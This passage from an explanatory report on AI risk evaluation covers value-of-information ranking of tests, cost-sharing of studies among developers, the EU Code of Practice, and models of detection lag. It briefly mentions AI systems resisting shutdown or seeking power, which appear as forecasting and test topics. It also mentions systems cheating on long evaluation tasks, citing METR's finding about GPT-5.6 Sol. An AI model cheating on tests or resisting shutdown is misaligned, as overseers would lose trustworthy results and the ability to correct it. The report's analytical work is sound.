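| Shutdown mechanisms | 2 | 5–6% |
| Access control and licensing | 1 | about 4% |

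Counting the inputs in each group would give exactly the same order. Limits on computing power also protect against three of the threats, but the ranking leaves them out. Someone who used the ranking to set research priorities would mostly be following the way the inputs were grouped.

SaferAI originally planned to apply its quantitative method to loss of control as well, but in the 2026 debate its researchers said they were now taking a very different, more qualitative approach. They agreed with the critic that loss of control is unlike nuclear safety, but thought analysts could still construct plausible paths to harm for cyber attacks, for instance with the ATT&CK catalogue. The change of approach for loss of control seems sensible, because when people don't agree on the paths to harm, describing each path and the evidence for it is more useful for finding tests than a precise probability.

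### Scoring questions without a full model

Analysts can also rank questions without agreeing on a causal model, by asking people how much a particular answer would change their estimate of the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this for the risk that AI causes human extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists, some very worried about AI and others sceptical. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Both groups' views changed little. The sceptics mostly wanted to see whether AI causes concrete harm, while the worried participants cared more about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI.

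For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events before 2100 would most change their estimate of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. After a quick screening, eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 worried experts took a selection of these questions and estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Not everyone answered every question.

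The score is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Here uncertainty means entropy, which is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

> H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)
>
> score = 1 − (expected H after the answer) / (H now)

This is similar to a first-order Sobol index, but uses entropy instead of variance. McCaslin and colleagues call it value of information, although it measures a change in belief and involves no decision.

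These were some of the average scores:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting or other essentials | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
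| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The question about a million deaths therefore scored highest for the superforecasters, and the one about aligned AI scored highest for the experts. But these rankings are fragile. One superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of essential services by 2030, but would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That gives a score of 25%. Without this person, the average for the question would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters gave most of these answers in 2023, so people might rank the questions quite differently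 today.

The results suggest that looking for informative questions is worthwhile. For events up to 2030, the superforecasters found the questions from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This difference was statistically significant.

It is difficult to guess what other people will find informative. To save the experts' time, colleagues who knew their views well helped choose the questions. For 2030, the colleagues' ratings were negatively correlated with the experts' ratings. The experts ranked second a question that had been picked at random from the bottom half of the list. Evaluators may make the same mistake if they cut a long list of possible tests down to a few before anyone analyses them properly.

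Conditional estimates can contradict a forecaster's overall estimate. For example, someone who sees a 10% chance of an event that would make extinction 5% likely can't consistently put the total risk of extinction at 0.25%, because that path alone adds 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues report that participants often made this kind of error at first. There is also little evidence that forecasts over several decades are accurate.

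Most of these questions can't help choose an evaluation because their answers will arrive decades too late. But the same method works with test results. An analyst could ask experts how likely a proposed test is to find that an AI system resists shutdown, and how much that finding would change their estimate of the risk. The experts can draw on any path they consider plausible, including ones missing from the formal model. Their answers still show only what would persuade them, which may not be good evidence.

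### Checks before acting on a ranking

An evaluator can build more than one model and check whether the same test ranks near the top in each. In the example with attackers and success rates, attackers account for 69% of the variance in one version and 35% in the other. If both versions are equally plausible, the average is 52%, so neither factor clearly ranks first. The evaluator could pick the cheaper study, or first find out whether criminals respond to higher success rates.

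The rival models should come from people who disagree. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* suggests putting one's own probabilities into someone else's model. If two experts get similar totals when they use the same model but very different totals when each uses their own, they disagree mostly about the model's structure, and more precise inputs won't resolve the disagreement.

Another check is to ask the experts for the total harm before showing them the model. If they estimate $400m a year and the model estimates $40m, each expert should explain what might be missing. The gap doesn't show which number is right, but the explanations may reveal a path or dependency to add to the model. SaferAI's researchers want to run this check but say they have lacked the time and money. Using human experts for a single scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

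Comparing a model with real events is a stronger test. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for uplift studies before the results are known. One of their models also predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. They expect such a rise to be visible in security companies' data. If it doesn't appear, something in the model is probably wrong. But a rise wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because attackers' methods are changing at the same time as AI systems.

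None of this will reveal a path that no one has imagined, so evaluators should keep some of their budget for open-ended testing. They could give skilled testers a broad goal, such as causing as much damage as possible in a simulated company, and let them choose the method. There is no good formula for how much to spend on this, but the share should grow if testing or incident reports keep revealing paths missing from the model. The analyst can then add each new path to the model and rerun the ranking.

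## How should evaluation work be divided among developers?

Developers should jointly study the parts of a risk model that are the same for all of them, and each should test the parts that depend on its own system. For example, three companies with similar AI models can share one estimate of how many ransomware gangs there are. Each company still needs to test its own safeguards, because testing a competitor's wouldn't show whether its own work.

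| Question | Same for every developer? | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would attempt an attack? | Mostly | Police, intelligence agencies, researchers who study criminals |
| How much harm would happen without AI? | Yes | Government statisticians, insurers |
| How much does a given level of capability help people? | Mostly | One uplift study covering several companies' systems |
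| What can this system do? | No | The developer or an outside evaluator |
| Do its safeguards work? | No | The developer or an outside evaluator |
| Who can use it, and how many people do? | No | The developer |

Several developers can use a study like the biological trial in the sixth section, because its participants had access to models from three companies. But the effect of capability on people varies somewhat between systems. Two models with equal benchmark scores may differ in how well they explain a procedure to a novice or notice a mistake in a photo.

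Shared studies could cover much of the uncertainty. In the four-factor example in the third section, the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage accounted for 87% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. If none of these depended on the AI system, each developer would have only the remaining 13% to investigate alone. Its decisions may still depend mostly on that 13%, so developers can't use these percentages to decide how to split the budget.

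Results about common factors also last longer. A developer that replaces its model after six months has to test the new model's safeguards, but it can still use an existing estimate of the number of gangs.

Attackers can switch between systems. If three equally capable models are available and only one has good safeguards, a criminal will use one of the other two. The developer of the safeguarded model, looking only at its own system, may conclude that its safeguards prevent almost nothing, although safeguards on all three models would prevent a lot of harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that society accepts risk from all the companies together, while most of the discussion is about each company's own procedures. Somebody therefore has to model the systems jointly, and no single developer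 has the information to do so.

### Who would pay for a shared study?

In the fourth section, a test that was right 80% of the time was worth $2.8m to a developer deciding whether to buy a safeguard. Suppose three developers face exactly the same decision, the true answer is the same for all of them, and the study that provides this evidence costs $4m. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $1.2m. Together the three would gain $8.4m, or $4.4m after paying for the study. In general, a shared study is worth running if

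> EVSI₁ + EVSI₂ + … + EVSIₙ > cost of the study

where each term is the expected value of the study to one developer.

If the three developers split the cost equally, each pays $1.33m and comes out about $1.47m ahead. But each would do better if the other two paid. Those two would pay $2m each and still come out $0.8m ahead, while the third would gain $2.8m without paying. If all three wait for the others, nobody runs the study. They could avoid this by each promising to pay only if the others do, because nobody could then drop out and still get the result. A regulator could also charge each of them a fee.

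The case for sharing gets weaker if the systems differ. Suppose the study tests only one developer's system, and each of the other two systems causes the same amount of harm as that one only some of the time. Using the formula from the fourth section, the value in millions of dollars is:

| Chance that another system matches the tested one | Accuracy of the result for that system | Value to each of the other developers | Total value to all three |
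|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 62% | 0 | 2.8 |

The study is worth its $4m only if the systems match at least 77% of the time. Before paying for it, the developers could run a few cheap benchmarks on all three systems to see how similar they are.

Developers may also differ in whether the study could change their decisions. A developer that could buy the safeguard for $3m would buy it whatever the study found, so it has no reason to contribute to the study. The other two would still gain $5.6m, which is enough to justify running it. If the study could change only one developer's decision, it would not be worth running.

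So far, each developer has counted a dollar of harm to other people as a dollar of its own costs. If each counted that dollar as 60 cents instead, it would buy the safeguard only after a high result from the study. The study would then be worth about $0.9m to each developer and $2.6m to all three combined, so they wouldn't pay for it even if they shared the cost.

The study is now worth much more to society than before. Without it, no developer buys the safeguard, and AI-caused harm averages $25m per developer. If the study is run, each developer buys the safeguard after a high result, and harm and safeguard costs together average $18.2m per developer. That saves $6.8m per developer, or $20.4m in all. The total saving is five times the cost of the study, which is a strong argument for public funding.

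If developers count a dollar of harm as only 50 cents, they won't buy the safeguard even after a high result. The study is then worthless unless somebody can make them buy the safeguard. Without evidence, a regulator with that power would require all three to buy it, and the study would save $8.4m by showing when this was unnecessary.

If several developers rely on the same study and it is wrong, they will all make the wrong decision. Running separate studies gives them a chance to notice when one of them gets a strange result. Ziosi and colleagues warn that uncoordinated work on AI risk management may produce a lot of duplication. Some duplication is still worthwhile, and a second team could repeat the parts of a shared study that most affect the decision.

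### Which tests can a regulator reasonably demand?

A regulator can decide who tests what by requiring certain tests, but under EU law those requirements must be suitable, necessary and balanced. In a *Science* paper that came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, Mougan and colleagues explain what each of these conditions could mean for AI evaluations.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria. The evaluation should be realistic, so a hacking test should make the model work with incomplete information, as real attackers do. It should be sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's performance, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails. It should be specific to the risk, for example by measuring a skill needed for one step of an attack. And it should be rigorous,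 meaning valid and reliable.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with a smaller burden. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and how much it disrupts or intrudes on the company, such as by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupting its service.

Suppose that test A costs $10,000 and catches 50% of dangerous models, test B costs $50,000 and catches 80%, and test C costs $80,000 and catches 70%. Nobody should require C, because B catches more and costs less. A and B are on the frontier, the set of tests that no cheaper test can match. In the balancing step, the regulator still has to decide whether catching another 30% of dangerous models is worth an extra $40,000.

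Mougan and colleagues say the balance should depend on the model's estimated risk, how confident the regulator is in that estimate, and the size of the company. A large developer with many users can therefore expect more demanding tests than a start-up. They also consider how far a company created its own constraints. If a company chooses its launch date and leaves only a week for testing, it presumably has little basis for objecting that a longer test would delay the launch.

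The fourth section used their example of a criminal who looks for unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare the three evaluations roughly as follows:

| Evaluation | Main advantage | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | A clear failure suggests that the risk is low | Low: self-contained, with a simple setup |
| BountyBench | Tasks cover more of the attack process, so it distinguishes better between models and shows where they fail | Higher: evaluators must connect several systems |
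| CyberGym | Many varied flaws, and a realistic test of the whole process from discovery to exploitation | Apparently the highest, mostly computing costs |

They conclude that all three methods have versions on the frontier, because each can reach levels of effectiveness that the other two can't reach with as little burden. They judged this from the tests' descriptions, which don't give numbers for effectiveness or burden. They ask researchers who build new evaluations to document both, which would make such comparisons much easier.

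When dividing evaluation work, it helps to separate developing a test from running it. Building CyberGym from scratch would be an enormous burden for a developer, but now that it exists, other developers only have to run it. Paying once for a good test that everyone can use therefore lowers the burden on each company, so a regulator can reasonably ask companies to do more.

Mougan and colleagues use "informational value" to mean how much an evaluation reveals about a risk, not how much it would improve a decision. In the balancing step, the regulator could also ask what the company would do after each possible result.

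Several AI Office staff co-wrote the paper in a personal capacity, so its framework is not official policy. Simeon Campos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI also co-wrote it.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The AI Act's duty to evaluate systemic risks has applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet this duty. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the law.

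Companies that sign have to consider at least four risks:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of control
3. cyber attacks
4. harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, companies must write scenarios, use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling, and estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate can be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high impact". A company can therefore comply without producing a risk model that could be used to rank its uncertainties.

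Companies also have to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. The Code doesn't require them to use the risk model to choose these tests. But it says that the parts of the analysis may overlap and that companies may need to repeat them, so a company can build a rough model first, test what matters most in it, and then update the model.

The Code already separates some of the common factors from the rest. It requires companies to collect "model-independent information" from sources such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. This information can inform the assessment of several models and should also influence how companies design their evaluations. But each company has to collect it, although the Code recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure.

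Few enough companies are involved for sharing to be practical. The experts who led the drafting of this part of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these obligations, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. If five companies split the $4m study equally, each would pay $800,000, and if 15 did, each would pay about $270,000.

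The required amount of testing depends on the stage of development. Companies run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they define in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. If the results are worrying, they have to look more closely. Before they put a model on the EU market, they must do a full assessment, with evaluations that meet much stricter standards. For instance, evaluators must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could, and under the Code, 20 working days is an appropriate minimum for most tests.

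A company can avoid some of this work if its model is similar to one it has already assessed. The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different scenario.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

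If a model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk or have to repeat any earlier assessment that still applies. This is a sensible way to save money, but the benchmarks can miss a dangerous difference between the two models, especially if both get nearly everything right. The Code therefore requires a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

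This rule saves work within a company more than between companies. A company can use another model as the reference only if it knows that model's design, capabilities and safeguards well. The Code assumes that a company has this knowledge about its own models, and about another model if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including that model's parameters. Competitors rarely share that much, so two companies with almost identical models will usually both have to do the full assessment.

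The Commission supervises these companies through its AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Companies that sign the Code also have to send the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market. The report includes the results of the risk modelling, all evaluation results relevant to the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

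These powers let the AI Office check whether a company tested its model properly, but they don't help it decide which further test would be most useful.

### How spending on tests affects early warning

One reason to spend more on evaluations is to notice a dangerous capability soon after it appears. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They assume that danger can be measured on a single scale, each test checks for a particular level of danger, and tests never give false alarms. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but not too high.

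If r is the sensitivity of the tests at each level, the probability that the evaluators detect nothing above level y in a system whose true level is z is

> P(nothing detected above y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to z

If the sensitivity is constant, this is exp(−r × distance). Evaluators are therefore likely to miss a system only slightly over a threshold, and they become more likely to notice as later systems go further past it.

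In one set of examples, danger runs from 0 to 10. Bova and colleagues compare a sensitive set of tests with another that is a quarter as sensitive:

| How testing changes with the level of danger | Chance of never noticing that AI has crossed the threshold: sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, equally good tests at all levels | Close to 0 | Just under 10% |
| Threshold at 5, hardly any testing above 6 | About 10% | About 40% |
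| Threshold well above 6, hardly any testing above 6 | More than 80% | More than 80% |

In the last row, the quality of the easier tests makes almost no difference, because nobody is testing for the danger that matters.

Bova and colleagues then consider how to spend a limited budget over time. If evaluators test only for dangers slightly beyond those they have already found, their estimates fall increasingly behind. If they test only near a distant threshold, they can't tell that AI is approaching it and may be unprepared when AI reaches it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two kinds of test. They also find that evaluators who start late are at a disadvantage, because they have to build the same tests in less time and know less about where to aim them.

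They also simulate competition between developers. Spending on new tests starts high, then falls as developers gain more from releasing models quickly. The early tests work well for a while, so the danger seems well understood, but they eventually stop working as AI advances, and the evaluators miss the threshold. The fall in spending is an assumption based on earlier models of technology races. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if competition reduced spending on tests, but it isn't evidence that competition does so.

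The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to work out how sensitive the tests were in real evaluations by METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research. Real tests can also give false alarms, and danger has more than one dimension.

A later model, from *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), starts from METR's measurements of how long people need for the tasks that AI can complete. In METR's data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the cost of having an AI system attempt it. In the model, a full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. If the budget is too small, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first.

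Bova simulates evaluations every three months from 2025 to 2030 and checks when they detect that AI has reached a time horizon of about two weeks. One method estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the results, as METR does, and works well even with a much smaller budget. The other adds up the success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, which resembles the usual practice of setting a threshold for a benchmark score. With a reduced budget, this second method detects the two-week horizon late or not at all, because the system can't earn points for tasks that the evaluator has dropped.

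This suggests that a better analysis of the same results can partly replace expensive tests. But the comparison favours the curve, because the simulated systems' success rates follow the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real systems may behave differently on long tasks, and some cheat, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The simulation also assumes that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A task twice as long costs twice as much, so at that rate the cost of a full evaluation would double about every three months. Most of that cost comes from the hardest tasks, so halving the budget removes only the tasks in about the last doubling of length. A developer that can't afford the full evaluation can therefore still learn a lot from a cheaper one, as long as it doesn't treat the missing tasks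 as evidence of safety.

### Who controls the risk model?

A developer that sets a risk model's assumptions also determines which tests look worthwhile. In the safeguard example, the AI-caused harm was either $5m or $45m a year, and a perfect test was worth $6m. If the developer put the higher figure at $15m instead, the safeguard could prevent at most $12m of harm and would never be worth its $16m price. The test would then be worth nothing, and the developer could use the calculation to justify skipping it. Overestimating the safeguard's price could lead to the same conclusion.

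This can happen without dishonesty, because the range for such a factor is often so wide that a reasonable person could pick either figure, and the company's staff know which one would delay the launch.

Developers can't hand over the whole risk model to someone else, because they know their systems best. Caputo and colleagues say that companies have much of the technical expertise and are closest to the technology, but that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. They expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which are also the most dangerous. They think outside auditors and government rules would make cutting corners less likely but wouldn't entirely prevent it.

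One proposal is for government bodies such as AI security institutes to supply information about threats while companies test capabilities. Governments are better able to find out what criminal groups can do, for example. Developers would also no longer set some of the most influential assumptions in their risk models themselves. If an institute published a range for the number of attackers, every developer would have to use it or explain why not.

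A government body can also be biased. It may depend on companies for access to their models and hire staff from them, and Caputo and colleagues warn that auditors and regulators could come to serve the industry they supervise. An institute might also keep its reasoning secret for security, which would prevent outsiders from checking its figures. One precaution is to rank the tests twice, once with the developer's assumptions and once with an outsider's. If a test ranks near the top only with the outsider's assumptions, the two sides can discuss the assumptions that caused the difference.

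The Code of Practice requires companies to appoint qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to a safe one or the company can't find qualified evaluators after making a real effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators must get enough access, information, time and resources. Access can include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the Code doesn't explicitly let evaluators decide which tests to run or change the risk model's assumptions, so even one with excellent access could spend a month on a question that hardly matters.

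Outsiders may also be unable to check the assumptions, because companies only have to publish summaries of their reports, and only when this is needed to reduce risks. The AI Office receives the full reports, so it has to do most of the checking. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

A newer idea is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

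Embedded evaluators could be especially useful for estimating the factors that differ between systems, but much less useful for estimating the number of attackers. They might see an unreleased model early enough to influence its tests, and notice when a company leaves an evaluation result out of its report. How much control they have would depend on whether they can question the risk model, request their own tests and publish the results without the company's permission.

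They would also have to be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This definition excludes anyone on the company's payroll but might include someone who works in its offices and is paid by another organization.

### Does anyone allocate tests by value of information?

None of the evaluation programmes described here is known to do this. The Code doesn't require it, and Mougan and colleagues' framework compares tests without calculating how they would change decisions. Marx's prototype ranked events by EVPPI, but few of those events concerned AI.

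UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, spent its first year on systems that it expected to match or surpass the best existing ones. This rule is reasonable when nobody knows much about the newest models, but it doesn't determine what to test them for, and it could miss a slightly weaker model that has poor safeguards and far more users.

Older models can also become more dangerous after release, for instance when someone finds a new way around their safeguards or gives them better tools. Retesting all of them would be very expensive. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similarly trained models and testing one from each group. As with the shared study above, this saves money only if the models in a group respond alike, and Caputo and colleagues say evaluators still have to establish whether the models do.

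A public institute could use value of information to choose studies without a complete risk model. It could ask developers in advance what each would do after a high result and after a low one, and estimate how much the result would improve their decisions. It would then add up the gains across developers, including reductions in harm to other people that the developers might not count, and fund the studies with the largest total gain for their cost.

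If each developer paid in proportion to how much it expected to benefit from the study, some might falsely say that the result wouldn't change their plans so that they could pay less. A flat fee would remove that incentive, but it would also charge developers whose decisions really don't depend on the study.
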